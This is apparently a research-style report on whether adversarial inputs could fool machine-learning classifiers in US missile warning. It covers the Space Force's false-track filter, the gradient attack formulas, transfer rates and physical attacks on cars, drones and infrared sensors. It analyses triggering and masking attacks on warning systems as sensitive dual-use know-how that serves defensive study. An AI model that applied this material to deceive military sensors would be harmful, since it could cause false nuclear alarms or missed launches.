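# Adversarial examples against machine-learning classifiers in missile warning

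## How missile warning works and where learned classifiers sit in it

Missile warning means detecting missile launches anywhere on Earth and alerting governments and military commanders while there is still time to act. The United States does this with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and large ground radars, which detect the missile itself once it has climbed above their horizon. Both kinds of sensor also detect many things that are not missiles, so software and people have to sort the missiles from everything else. Since 2022, the US Space Force has been paying for machine learning to take over part of this sorting.

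A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, here "real launch" or "not a launch". In older software an engineer writes the rules, while a learned classifier is trained on many past cases labeled with the right answers. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The classifier can be very accurate on inputs that resemble its training cases and still misclassify an input that someone has altered to cause that error. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. A forest fire that the software mistakes for a launch is not one, because nobody designed the fire to cause the mistake. The question for missile warning is whether a hostile state could arrange what the satellites and radars record so that a learned classifier makes the mistake that state wants.

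There are two ways to create such an input. A digital attack edits individual values in the recorded data. A real adversary usually cannot do this, because the data travels from the satellite to the ground over military links. An adversary who had broken into those links would also have simpler options than fooling a classifier. A physical attack changes the scene or the signal before the sensor records it, for example with a heat source on the ground or a device that alters a radar echo.

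### One launch, from exhaust plume to assessment

The fullest public description of the American procedure is a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is in charge of nuclear forces. A redacted copy became public in 2018. Hayes (2026) goes through it point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* and cautions that newer orders may have replaced it and that much of the equipment has probably changed. The outline of the procedure seems to have held up, though, and warning crews have since described parts of it to journalists.

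When a ballistic missile is launched, the first sensor to detect it is normally a satellite in the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the main American warning constellation. The sensor records a bright spot against a background that, according to STRATCOM, includes aurora, solar glare and interference. Hayes notes that jet afterburners also give off strong heat signatures. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that forest fires and volcanic eruptions showed up on the satellites of the older Defense Support Program (DSP). The SBIRS satellite sends its data to a relay ground station, which passes it to a mission control station at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado.

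A single bright spot reveals little, so software joins successive detections into a track, a series of sightings treated as one moving object. From the track it can work out the object's speed, direction and rough flight path. Two satellites viewing the same plume from different angles can locate it in three dimensions. For regional warning, STRATCOM considered this "stereo" view important enough to rate an area as fully covered only when all of it was in view of two satellites.

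Classification comes next and involves two questions. The first, which STRATCOM calls "detection", is whether the event is a missile launch or noise. The second, "discrimination", is whether a launch threatens anyone the United States wants to protect. A space launch from a friendly range, for example, is a real event but not a threat. The learned component that the Space Force has described in public addresses the first question. It is a track filter, a classifier that labels tracks as real or false after the sensor software has formed them.

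An operator then reviews the track. Members of Mission Delta 4, the Space Force unit that runs missile warning, described this process in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*. When a tone sounds, the operator checks the trajectory and the profile that the track is building up, and a second experienced operator does the same. The crew then notifies the Combined Space Operations Center, which alerts forces in the danger area. About half a dozen people work on each track. They repeated this process many times on the night of 13 April 2024, when Iran sent about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones towards Israel. Ayre (2026) writes in *Seconds Matter* that timelines shrink from minutes to seconds once tracks begin to fill the screens.

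The 2011 instruction also calls for "two action release", which means that the operator has to do two separate things to send a warning message, such as pressing the release button twice. This guards against sending a message by accident. One person can perform both actions, and the site commander may drop the requirement in a crisis.

Minutes later, the missile rises into the view of a ground radar, if there is one on its path. Early-warning radars stand at Clear in Alaska, Cape Cod in Massachusetts, Beale in California, Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in the United Kingdom. Combat Forces Command, the Space Force's operational arm, has also accepted for missile warning the new Long Range Discrimination Radar at Clear, which is designed to tell lethal from non-lethal objects in a crowded sky. If a radar finds an object where the infrared track predicts one, the warning has what the military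 calls dual phenomenology, meaning that two types of sensor that rely on different physics, usually infrared and radar, both indicate an attack. The reasoning is that an innocent cause is unlikely to fool both, because something that gives off heat like a missile need not reflect radio waves like one. It is harder to say whether this reasoning holds against deliberate deception.

The reports come together at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, which the U.S. Space Force's *Cheyenne Mountain Systems Center* describes as the initial correlation point for data from ground and space sensors. The staff there relay the data but do not assess it. For an attack on North America, the commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian aerospace command, assesses the event and warns both governments. Regional commanders report on attacks in their own areas, and STRATCOM makes the assessment if the responsible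 command cannot. The recipients include the US president and the secretary of defense.

The chain just described is for strategic warning, where in STRATCOM's words "there is little room for error". Short-range missiles leave no time for it, so regional commanders have adopted what the instruction terms "assured" warning, in which crews send reports as fast as they can and accept that more of them will be false. The same satellites and the same control station at Buckley feed both channels. A deceptive track that would probably be rejected before it reached NORAD's commander might therefore well be sent out as a regional warning, and Hayes worries that in today's centralised system such an error could spread upwards within minutes.

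### Two errors, and two attacks to match them

A warning system can raise a false alarm, by reporting a launch that did not happen, or miss a launch that did. STRATCOM's instruction defines close equivalents for regional warning. A "false report" is a released report of an event that did not occur or did not meet the criteria for release, and the crew must cancel it at once. A "mission failure" is an event that met the criteria but that no operator released. These terms suggest that STRATCOM considers a missed launch the worse error, at least in regional warning.

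Any filter has a setting for how much evidence it requires, and changing that setting to reduce false alarms tends to increase missed launches, and vice versa. STRATCOM acknowledged in 2011, well before anyone proposed machine learning for the job, that crews and engineers can adjust the balance but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

An adversary might want to cause either error. A triggering attack makes the warning system report a launch that did not happen, while a masking attack makes it miss or discard a real one. Both terms describe outcomes for the whole system rather than for one classifier, because a track that fools the filter still has to get past an operator and perhaps a radar.

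### False Track Reduction using Machine Learning

The best-documented learned component in missile warning is False Track Reduction using Machine Learning. It began as an entry in the first "Fight Tonight" competition, an in-house contest held in 2022 by Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment. A team under Anita McCorvey, whose office maintained the SBIRS and DSP satellites, won $3 million for the idea. Nearly every public figure about the project comes from one article by the command's press office, *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), which put the total budget at $5.4 million. Northrop Grumman, the defence contractor, wrote the algorithms. *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* (Reim) adds that they apply to tracks from the SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit,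 a high orbit in which a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and so watches the same region continuously.

The filter uses dozens of features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude, to classify the track as real or false in real time. Its developers used logs of past operations. It fits into the existing ground system without changing the older processing algorithms. From this description, the classifier appears to work on numbers that other software computes from a track, not on the infrared image itself. If so, an attacker could fool it by altering a few pixels only if the alteration carried through the tracking software and changed how the object seems to move.

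According to Sodders, Space Force personnel follow more than 6,500 potential missile events each month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These false alarms are false tracks inside the system that crews have to dismiss, not warnings sent out to anyone. That works out to roughly five real events a month and nearly 6,500 false ones. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 false and real tracks, the algorithms cut the false tracks by 80% and discarded no real event. The same cut would leave about 1,300 tracks a month, including the five or so real events. A crew on watch around the clock would then see a track about every half hour instead of every six or seven minutes, and there would still be some 240 false tracks for each real one.

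Sodders does not give the number of real launches among the 100,000 tracks, and the worth of the zero depends on it.

The figure of five real events a month is less certain than the arithmetic suggests, because it conflicts with other figures from the same service. An older report in Air & Space Forces Magazine put a typical year at over 300 missile events and over 10,000 events of interest, or about 25 and 830 a month. In July 2025, Grim reported in *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians* that Mission Delta 4 had tracked thousands of launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years, by its commanding general's count. Even 2,000 launches over that period would average more than 80 a month. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in a single quiet shift at Buckley.

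Perhaps the press office counted only some launches as real events, or only the tracks from certain satellites. Perhaps the ratio of 1,200 to one came from an unusually calm period. Outsiders can't check because, as Hayes notes, no current public data give the number of events that crews detect and dismiss each day. With 80 real launches among 6,500 tracks, the ratio would be about 80 to one. Real launches would still be rare among the tracks, and that rarity is what matters for judging a filter. The figures of five and 1,200 are best treated as one office's round numbers.

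#### Does the operator still see the discarded tracks?

Public accounts differ on how much the filter removes from the operator's view, which is the most important point for masking attacks. Sodders describes the purpose as reducing the "false events presented to operators". In the same article, McCorvey describes eliminating false tracks and minimising what the operator has to read, leaving only the final decision. By McCorvey's account, a track that the filter labels false disappears from the operator's queue.

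John Stengel, who directs the relevant business at Northrop Grumman, described the software differently to C4ISRNET, a military technology news outlet. He said it flags a track as unlikely to be a real missile but still shows it to the operator "to make sure and make that decision". He added that he had never heard of replacing the human in such a role.

If Stengel is right, the filter only labels tracks. A real launch that fooled it would still appear on a screen, with a misleading label, and the operator could catch the error. If the press office is right, the filter withholds tracks, so a successful masking attack would remove the launch from infrared review before any human had looked. Only withholding tracks would cut the number to review from 6,500 to 1,300. Labeling would leave all 6,500 on the screen but make most of them quicker to dismiss.

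The accounts could both be true. The filter might drop plainly false tracks and show doubtful ones with a flag, or it might send doubtful tracks to a second list that somebody checks when there is time. But neither Sodders nor C4ISRNET describes such a design, and it would be wrong to assume the safer arrangement just because a careful engineer would choose it.

Stengel also said that when a country modifies a weapon or fields a new one, the developers have to add it to the training scenarios so that the system can recognize it. In effect, he was admitting that a missile unlike anything in the training data is a weak spot, whether or not an adversary is trying to exploit the model.

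#### Did it enter service?

Space Systems Command planned operational acceptance, the formal step at which crews take over a new capability, by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025, which ended in March 2025. C4ISRNET and Reim reported the same schedule. There appears to be no public announcement that operational acceptance took place.

The lack of an announcement is slightly odd, since the Space Force does publicise such upgrades. On 25 April 2025, within weeks of the date planned for the filter, Space Systems Command announced that it had accepted another SBIRS ground upgrade, a set of mobile ground stations. The filter may have been delayed, entered service without a press release, or been included in a larger delivery. There is no evidence on record to favour any of these explanations, so it would be a mistake to describe False Track Reduction as either in use today or a failure.

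### The system around the filter in 2026

The last two DSP satellites took part in an exercise in early September 2026 and then moved to a graveyard orbit, Albon reports, ending a programme that had launched its first satellite in 1970. Its successor, SBIRS, is complete. The sixth and last SBIRS geosynchronous satellite launched in 2022, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System*. The same page gives fiscal year 2026 for the delayed first launch of the next generation, Next-Gen OPIR (for "overhead persistent infrared").

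A further constellation is due in medium Earth orbit, much lower than the SBIRS satellites. Sources conflict on when its first batch launches. ExecutiveGov's *SSC Completes CDR for Epoch 2 Missile Warning Satellites*, from September 2026, counts 12 satellites of that batch as already in orbit, but Collins (2026), in *BAE Systems-Made Missile Tracking Satellites for Space Force Pass Preliminary Design Review*, wrote in March that the batch would launch late in the year. More sensors, and more sensitive ones, will probably produce more false tracks. Stengel made the same point to C4ISRNET when explaining why his company considered machine learning "absolutely critical". The case for learned filters therefore gets stronger as the new satellites arrive, regardless of what happened to this particular filter.

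The ground software is changing too. On 23 September 2025, the squadron at Buckley that works with SBIRS data accepted the second delivery of FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution). Space Operations Command said the delivery adds new mission data processing to the squadron's work and that FORGE will eventually serve SBIRS and the newer satellites in every orbit. According to Space Systems Command, SciTec supplies the processing applications and Raytheon the underlying framework, and the open design lets more vendors add software. Neither announcement mentions machine learning or False Track Reduction, so an outsider cannot tell whether a filter written for the older ground system was carried over to FORGE, or whether SciTec's applications contain their own learned classifiers.

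Less is public about learned classifiers in radar. A December 2020 summary on Inknowvation, an aggregator of government research awards, describes a project to stop powerful missile-defence radars from wasting resources on objects that pose no threat. The contractor, TSC, had built prototype machine-learning algorithms and shown that the approach was feasible on a stand-in problem. The next phase was to adapt the algorithms to specific operational systems and validate them on measured data. The project shows interest in the approach, but not that a working radar uses a learned classifier.

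The newest and most ambitious plan dates from September 2026, when the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to the request, as quoted by Military Times, the software should fuse live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. It should display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. The unit says present tools have trouble telling closely spaced objects apart and keeping their models of threats current.

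The requested engine must produce alerts with confidence scores that can feed "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows", so the Pentagon wants at least the option of acting on an alert with no person reviewing it first. This is very different from Stengel's assurance about the human operator. The same software would also take in both infrared and radar data, although the point of dual phenomenology is to get a separate assessment from each. The Pentagon has only requested the engine so far, and the deadline for proposals passed just recently, on 24 September. Nothing in the article indicates that the engine would take over the formal warning chain to NORAD.

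Human operators may still outperform some of the automation used in missile warning. *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, a profile published by the military's own media service, DVIDS, credits one operator in a mobile warning unit with beating an automated task every time in both the speed and accuracy of missile reports. The profile is written to praise her and does not identify the task, and the automation may involve no machine learning. It does confirm that software already does some of the reporting.

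The Space Force and Northrop Grumman have not published False Track Reduction's model type, full list of features, training data, or threshold for counting a track as false. Whether FORGE or the radars use a learned model at all is not public. No published account describes a test in which someone deliberately altered the inputs to try to make the filter fail. An adversary would start with much the same gaps, except for whatever its intelligence services had collected, and would have to practise its attacks on a model of its own.

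## How adversarial inputs are computed, and when they work on an unseen model

An adversary that develops inputs on its own model depends on the real classifier making the same mistakes. In laboratory tests, attackers who know every detail of a model fool it almost every time, often with changes too small to see. The rate at which the same inputs fool a different model ranges from almost never to almost always, and for missile warning this rate matters far more than the success rate on the original model.

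### Computing the change

A classifier computes a score for each category and picks the highest. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss, which measures how far the scores are from the correct label. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase the loss, without changing the input by more than some limit.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every image they tried on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. The search was slow, and a later survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), calls it impractical.

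A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, published a shortcut that needs only one step. It uses the gradient, a list with one number per input value that gives how steeply the loss rises when that value increases slightly. Their "fast gradient sign method" is:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, L the loss and ∇ₓL the gradient. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each number in the gradient, so every pixel moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In their best-known example, a network classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after each pixel changed by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

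The method was designed to be fast rather than optimal, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out. A gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input, so one long step can miss better options. The usual remedy is to take many short steps and recompute the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this version, called projected gradient descent, the standard test:

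xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. After each step, the projection Π returns any value that has moved beyond the limit to the nearest allowed value. Mądry and colleagues ran this procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and reached very similar losses each time. From this they conjectured, but did not prove, that an attacker who relies on gradients probably cannot do much better.

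Both formulas produce any error at all. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label, t, reverses the sign and lowers the loss for that label instead, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the two versions side by side:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, t))

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. The difference is large when a classifier has a thousand categories, because an untargeted attack may only make it mistake one breed of dog for another, which is rarely what an attacker wants. The difference disappears with two categories, because only one wrong answer is possible. If a track filter can only label tracks "real" or "false", any error on a false track is a false alarm and any error on a real track is a missed launch. An attacker therefore chooses between triggering an alarm and masking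 a launch by choosing which track to alter. The difference would return in software that also identifies the type of missile or whom it threatens. For example, making a satellite launch look like an attack on North America would take a targeted attack.

### Ten thousand pixels and thirty features

Why should tiny changes have such large effects? Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the cause is simple addition, and the argument is easiest to follow in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. If w is the list of weights and η the change to the input, the new score is:

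w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

The attacker may change each input by at most ε. The score rises most when every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, η = ε · sign(w), because every term in w·η is then positive. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays fixed.

Comparing a large model with a small one requires putting their weights on the same scale. Suppose each model's weight vector has length 1 and is spread evenly over its n inputs. Each weight then has size 1/√n, so an attacker who changes each input by ε can shift the score by n × ε/√n = ε√n. The shift is 100ε for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, which has 10,000 inputs, and about 5.5ε for a classifier that uses 30 features of a track.

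If the inputs vary independently and each has a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 1, the score also has a standard deviation of 1, whatever the number of inputs. An attacker who changes every input by a hundredth of a standard deviation would shift the image score by one full standard deviation, which could easily change the classification of a borderline case. The same change to every input would shift the track score by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation. To shift the track score by a full standard deviation, the attacker would have to change each of its 30 features by about 18% of a standard deviation, and an engineer who plotted the data might well notice.

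Random noise lacks this advantage because about half of the random changes push the score the wrong way. Its typical effect in this linear model is ε, however many inputs there are. Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with computed changes on handwritten digits. About half of the digits were still classified correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but none were after computed changes about a sixteenth as large.

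According to its developers, the Space Force's track filter uses dozens of features, so it should offer less room for imperceptible changes than an image classifier does. This reasoning has limits, some of which favour the attacker.

The arithmetic is exact only for linear models. In one such model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with a single step. They extend the argument to neural networks by hypothesizing that networks behave almost linearly, and this has good experimental support. A decision tree, by contrast, compares features with fixed thresholds, so a track just below a threshold can change label after a tiny change to one feature. The Space Force's filter could be this kind of model.

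The figure of ε√n is also a maximum, reached only when the weights are spread evenly across the inputs. If a single input carries all the weight, the shift is only ε, however large the model. The count n should also include only the inputs that the attacker can change. A heat source on the ground alters the few pixels it fills, not the cloud tops in the rest of the picture, so a physical attack on an image classifier may have no more inputs to work with than an attack on a track filter.

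The most serious limit is that ε may not be small in missile warning. Image researchers keep it small so that a person comparing the two pictures would not notice the change, but nobody at Buckley has an unaltered version of a track to compare with. Mądry and colleagues define the allowed changes more generally, as those within the adversary's power, which is the right definition for missile warning. A state decides how its missiles fly and how hot its decoys burn, so it may be able to change a feature such as speed or altitude by a great deal. In that case, the advantage of having many inputs to change hardly matters.

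Physics ties the features together. Software computes them all from the same few detections, so an attacker who raises an object's apparent speed will also change the shape of its path. In a digital attack, the attacker can set 30 feature values independently, but in a physical attack they have to find a real event that produces all 30 at once.

### Getting the change through the sensor

A physical attacker cannot control the exact conditions in which the sensor records the scene. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) reports that changes computed for a digital image are usually too faint, and too thinly spread over the picture, for a camera to register. In 2017 these limits led to a dispute about whether adversarial examples mattered outside the laboratory. According to *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*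 (Czaja, Fendley and colleagues, 2018), one group tested examples computed for a single viewpoint, found that many stopped working from other viewpoints, and concluded that they posed little threat to self-driving cars.

The reply came from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Their method, expectation over transformation, builds the uncertainty into the calculation. The attacker writes down a range of conditions T, such as distances, angles, lighting and camera noise, and looks for the input x′ that does best on average over all of them:

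maximise E[ log P(target | t(x′)) ] over conditions t drawn from T,

while keeping E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] below a limit

E is the average, t(x′) is the altered object as the sensor would record it under condition t, and d measures how different it looks from the original. A computer draws a batch of random conditions, calculates how the object should change for each one, averages those changes, alters the object slightly in that direction, and repeats with a new batch.

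Athalye and colleagues first tried this on 1,000 photographs, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target. They made 1,000 random variations of each altered picture by rotating, shifting, rescaling, and brightening or darkening it, and adding noise. On average, the network gave the target label to 96.4% of a picture's variations. For simulated three-dimensional objects seen from many angles, the average was 83.4%, though the rate was much lower for some objects. Finally, they 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball in colour and took 100 photographs of each. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball as an espresso in 59.

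These results showed that physical adversarial examples can exist, but they are all white-box results, obtained with access to the network's weights. An example that works across a wider range of conditions also generally requires a larger change to the object. An attacker who is unsure of the weather, the viewing angle and the sensor has to allow for all of them, which makes the altered object more conspicuous.

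An attack on missile warning would have to account for many conditions, some of them unknown to the attacker. A capable state can use physics to estimate the effects of distance, angle, cloud and sensor noise, but not those of the processing on board the satellite or the software that joins detections into tracks. A track filter receives only what those stages pass on, so they belong in t as much as the weather does. Czaja and colleagues remark that precisely modelling every physical effect is unrealistic in most settings. Athalye and colleagues could print an object, photograph it and check the result in an afternoon, but an adversary can't run such tests with an American satellite's sensor.

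Recent results on driving are more favorable to attackers. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that printed patches stayed effective both when photographed and when placed in real street scenes. However, an ordinary camera at street range is far easier to attack than a satellite, and fooling a finished vehicle takes more than fooling an object detector on recorded scenes.

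### Transfer, and why an attacker on a warning system depends on it

Attackers without access to a model's weights have two broad options. They can query the model with many inputs and use its outputs to estimate the gradient, or they can compute the adversarial example on a substitute model (a surrogate) and hope it also works on the target. The second approach is called transfer.

An adversary practically cannot query a missile-warning system. Each query would require a real launch or heat source in view of American satellites, and the filter's answer would stay inside the ground station. The adversary might learn something if a false alarm became public or if forces visibly reacted, but this would provide only a handful of answers over years, and each attempt would also give the defenders data. The weights and training data are out of reach as well. The remaining option is a transfer attack,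 and *Contract And Conquer* (2026) stresses that such attacks are not guaranteed to succeed, even when they perform remarkably well in tests.

Szegedy and colleagues made the first transfer measurements and found that the results were uneven. They computed adversarial examples on each of six small models for handwritten digits and fed them to the other five. Examples from a network with two layers of 100 units caused a similar network, with 200 units per layer, to err only 6.6% of the time, while the rate in the opposite direction was 20.3%. The examples that transferred best came from a heavily constrained linear model. They fooled both of those networks nearly half the time, but the changes were also more than twice as large. Part of the gain in transfer therefore seems to come from making the changes more visible.

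The most thorough recent study is *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026). A deepfake detector is a fair stand-in for a track filter in one respect, since it has two labels, real and fake, and the attacker wants one of them. The team trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (general training before a network learns its specific task) and five sets of training data. They used two attacks to alter 2,000 fake images against each detector, then tested the altered images on all the other detectors, giving 3,540 source-target pairs per attack.

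The altered images succeeded more than 99% of the time against the detector used to compute them. Their average success rate against the other detectors was 7.21% for AutoAttack, a standard bundle of strong attacks, and 19.52% for CW-EOT, which follows Athalye and colleagues in averaging over small random rotations, shifts and noise so that the attack still works when conditions change.

Attacks succeeded much more often when the source and target detectors had more in common. The table gives the increase in success rate, in percentage points, when the two shared a given property, with other properties held fixed.

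| Shared by source and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Task training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad family of design only | 3.73 | 7.12 |

In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a study of attacks on self-driving software, a patch computed on one driving model worked about as well on a related model built around the same image-processing network. The experiment was meant to imitate a software update to a car. An attacker who has an earlier version of the target is in a much better position than one who has no version at all.

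Mamede and colleagues also checked, for each image, whether at least one of the available altered versions fooled the target. The average success rate was 64.48%, even after they excluded every source detector that shared the target's network design or its complete training data. A low average transfer rate therefore does not make a model robust, because for most images the attacker's collection contains at least one version that works.

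The attacker still has to know which version works. The 64.48% figure applies to an attacker who can try every version on the target and keep the best one, but an attacker would not get that feedback from a warning system. Without it, something like the 7% or 20% is a better guide, and even those figures come from digital attacks on image classifiers. Many of the detectors were also mediocre on types of fake they had not been trained on. None of these experiments used tracks. Two track filters trained by different countries would not share data and probably would not share a design, which suggests that attacks would transfer poorly between them. But both would have learned from the same physics of rocket flight, so they may rely on the same few features. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

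### Tests on commercial cars and drones

Products that researchers can buy but whose internal workings they cannot inspect are the closest public equivalent to a secret missile-warning classifier. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, a car's traffic-sign reader. Several groups then reported high success rates for altered signs, but nearly always against academic models.

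Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked those reports against four current car models from leading brands. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from the software, computed each on two surrogate models, printed the results and drove past them on a rooftop car park. Using stop signs and speed-limit signs, they tested 30 combinations three times each. In 28 of the 30, the car read the sign correctly every time. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

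The two combinations that worked succeeded in all three runs, both against the same car's stop-sign reader. One used the attack with the lowest published transfer rate (18.9%), while the attack with the highest (89.8%) failed in all ten of its combinations. Changing only the surrogate model made either successful combination fail. The three attacks had the best record of physical transfer at the time, but an attacker could not have predicted from the literature which combinations would work.

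Part of the explanation may lie outside the classifier. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory once they had detected it. Wang and colleagues showed a sign for as little as one second, removed it for a minute and then drove on, and the car still treated the sign as present. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to succeed every time the car might detect it. With five chances to detect the sign and an independent 50% chance of success at each, the attack would hide it 3% of the time. An attack that makes a sign appear has to succeed only once, so it would work 97% of the time at the same odds.

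When Wang and colleagues rescored the three hiding attacks to account for memory, the white-box success rates fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, from 87.1% to 45.1%, and from 47.5% to 5.2%. But memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign reader, and the one car the attacks fooled had it. Differences between the surrogates and the commercial models must account for much of the failure.

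*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which attacks that made a detector miss its object more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on the vehicle when the detector ran together with tracking, planning and control. Missile-warning software also joins detections into tracks, so an attack on it would likewise have to work across a series of detections.

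Attacks have worked better against drones than against cars. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes tests of printed patterns designed to make three consumer drones, which follow a person by camera, come too close. The best patterns succeeded in every physical trial on tracking models whose weights the team knew. Only one of the patterns then tried on the drones worked, but it worked on all three. In ten flights per drone, it made the two lightweight drones crash 60% and 80% of the time. The third, more advanced drone never crashed, but it came within nine metres in 60% of flights and within six metres in 30%. The same pattern had the highest transfer rate in the laboratory, at only 18.2%.

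A laboratory result can therefore greatly understate or overstate how vulnerable a particular product is. The drone team found out which pattern worked by flying the drones and watching. An adversary could rehearse in the same way against its own satellites and classifier, but it would learn whether the American classifier shared the weakness only during an actual attack.

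## Infrared sensors: imitating or hiding the heat of a launch

Infrared satellites usually detect a launch first, so an attacker has to deal with them before anything else. Researchers have fooled infrared classifiers with edited images and with objects as simple as a cold patch under a jacket, but their thermal cameras were at most a few kilometres from the people and vehicles they recorded. Most of the published tricks would have no measurable effect at the distance of a geosynchronous satellite, which is nearly 36,000 km up. A big enough fire is still visible from there, so some parts of a launch are much easier to imitate than others.

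### What a launch looks like from orbit

Rocket exhaust is mostly hot gas, which radiates strongly only at particular wavelengths. Chan (2001), in *A Radial Basis Function Neural Network Approach to Two-Color Infrared Missile Detection*, puts the brightest part of a powered missile's infrared signature near 4.3 micrometres (µm), where hot carbon dioxide radiates. Carbon dioxide in the air absorbs the same wavelengths, so at the centre of this band the lower atmosphere blocks most of the heat from the ground, and a missile stands out only after it has climbed above the densest air. At slightly shorter wavelengths, around 4 µm, the air is fairly transparent. A satellite observing at these wavelengths can detect a launch earlier, but it also picks up fires, furnaces and sunlight reflected from clouds. Such reflections caused a Soviet false alarm in 1983.

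From so far away, the plume is a very bright point with no recognisable shape, which the optics spread over a few pixels. It brightens suddenly at ignition, may dip when one stage burns out and the next ignites, and fades when the last engine stops, which for a long-range missile is a few minutes after ignition.

A missile also moves, slowly at first and then quickly. If it accelerates steadily at 10 metres per second squared, about the acceleration of gravity, it covers 500 metres in ten seconds, 18 km in a minute and 72 km in two. A wildfire front advancing at 10 km an hour moves less than 200 metres in a minute. A satellite directly above a missile climbing vertically would record little motion, which is one reason to want a second satellite at a different angle.

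### Two worked cases and the current detectors

Two master's theses from the Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Air Force's graduate school, show how a learned detector can use these properties. Chan's network, which relies on brightness and colour, was meant to warn pilots of heat-seeking missiles. Its data came from a test sensor on an aircraft, not a satellite. The sensor had 256 by 256 pixels and a spinning filter wheel that alternated between a "red" band in the region where carbon dioxide radiates and a "blue" band in the transparent region just below it. Burning exhaust is brighter in the red band, while sunlight glint is brighter in the blue.

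The software takes each pixel together with its eight neighbours and computes two measures of how much the pixel stands out:

Z = c / μ

H = (c − μ) / σ

Here c is the brightness of the central pixel, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its neighbours. Computing both measures in each of two bands gives four inputs to a small neural network. Chan trained the network to output 1 for a missile and 0 for background, using 2,000 cases with a missile and 10,000 without.

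On a frame from a flight that Chan had kept out of the training data, the network gave 401 pixels a missile probability above 95%, and only one of them was the missile. Keeping only the pixels that also scored above 95% in the next pair of frames left 99. Discarding faint pixels before running the network worked much better. This simple brightness cut-off removed all but 26 pixels, and the network then scored the missile close to 1 and the others 0.4 or less.

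The missile became harder to recognise once its motor stopped. During the boost phase, Chan could set the threshold score for declaring a missile as high as 0.85 and still detect it. After the motor cut out, the missile went undetected at any threshold above 0.45.

The test conditions favored the network because the missile stayed in one place on an empty test range, where it was the only strong source of heat, and the background images showed a beach and open countryside. Chan lists burning fuel, flares, exploding ordnance and industrial sites as typical causes of false alarms, but did not test the network against them. Both Z and H would be high for any small hot object, so only the comparison between the two bands separates exhaust from other small hot objects. Burning fuel also produces hot carbon dioxide, so it might well look like exhaust in that comparison.

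Chan's network did not use motion. In *Unresolved Object Detection Using Synthetic Data Generation and Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Sinn used it to locate targets in simulated satellite images. The targets were generic moving points, not plumes, and were too faint for a person to pick out in any single frame. Sinn's first network processed 16 frames of 32 by 32 pixels together using 3-D convolution, which applies filters across time as well as across the picture. It estimated the position of one point in every frame, with a median error (horizontal plus vertical) of 0.31 pixel, compared with 9.95 pixels for always guessing the centre.

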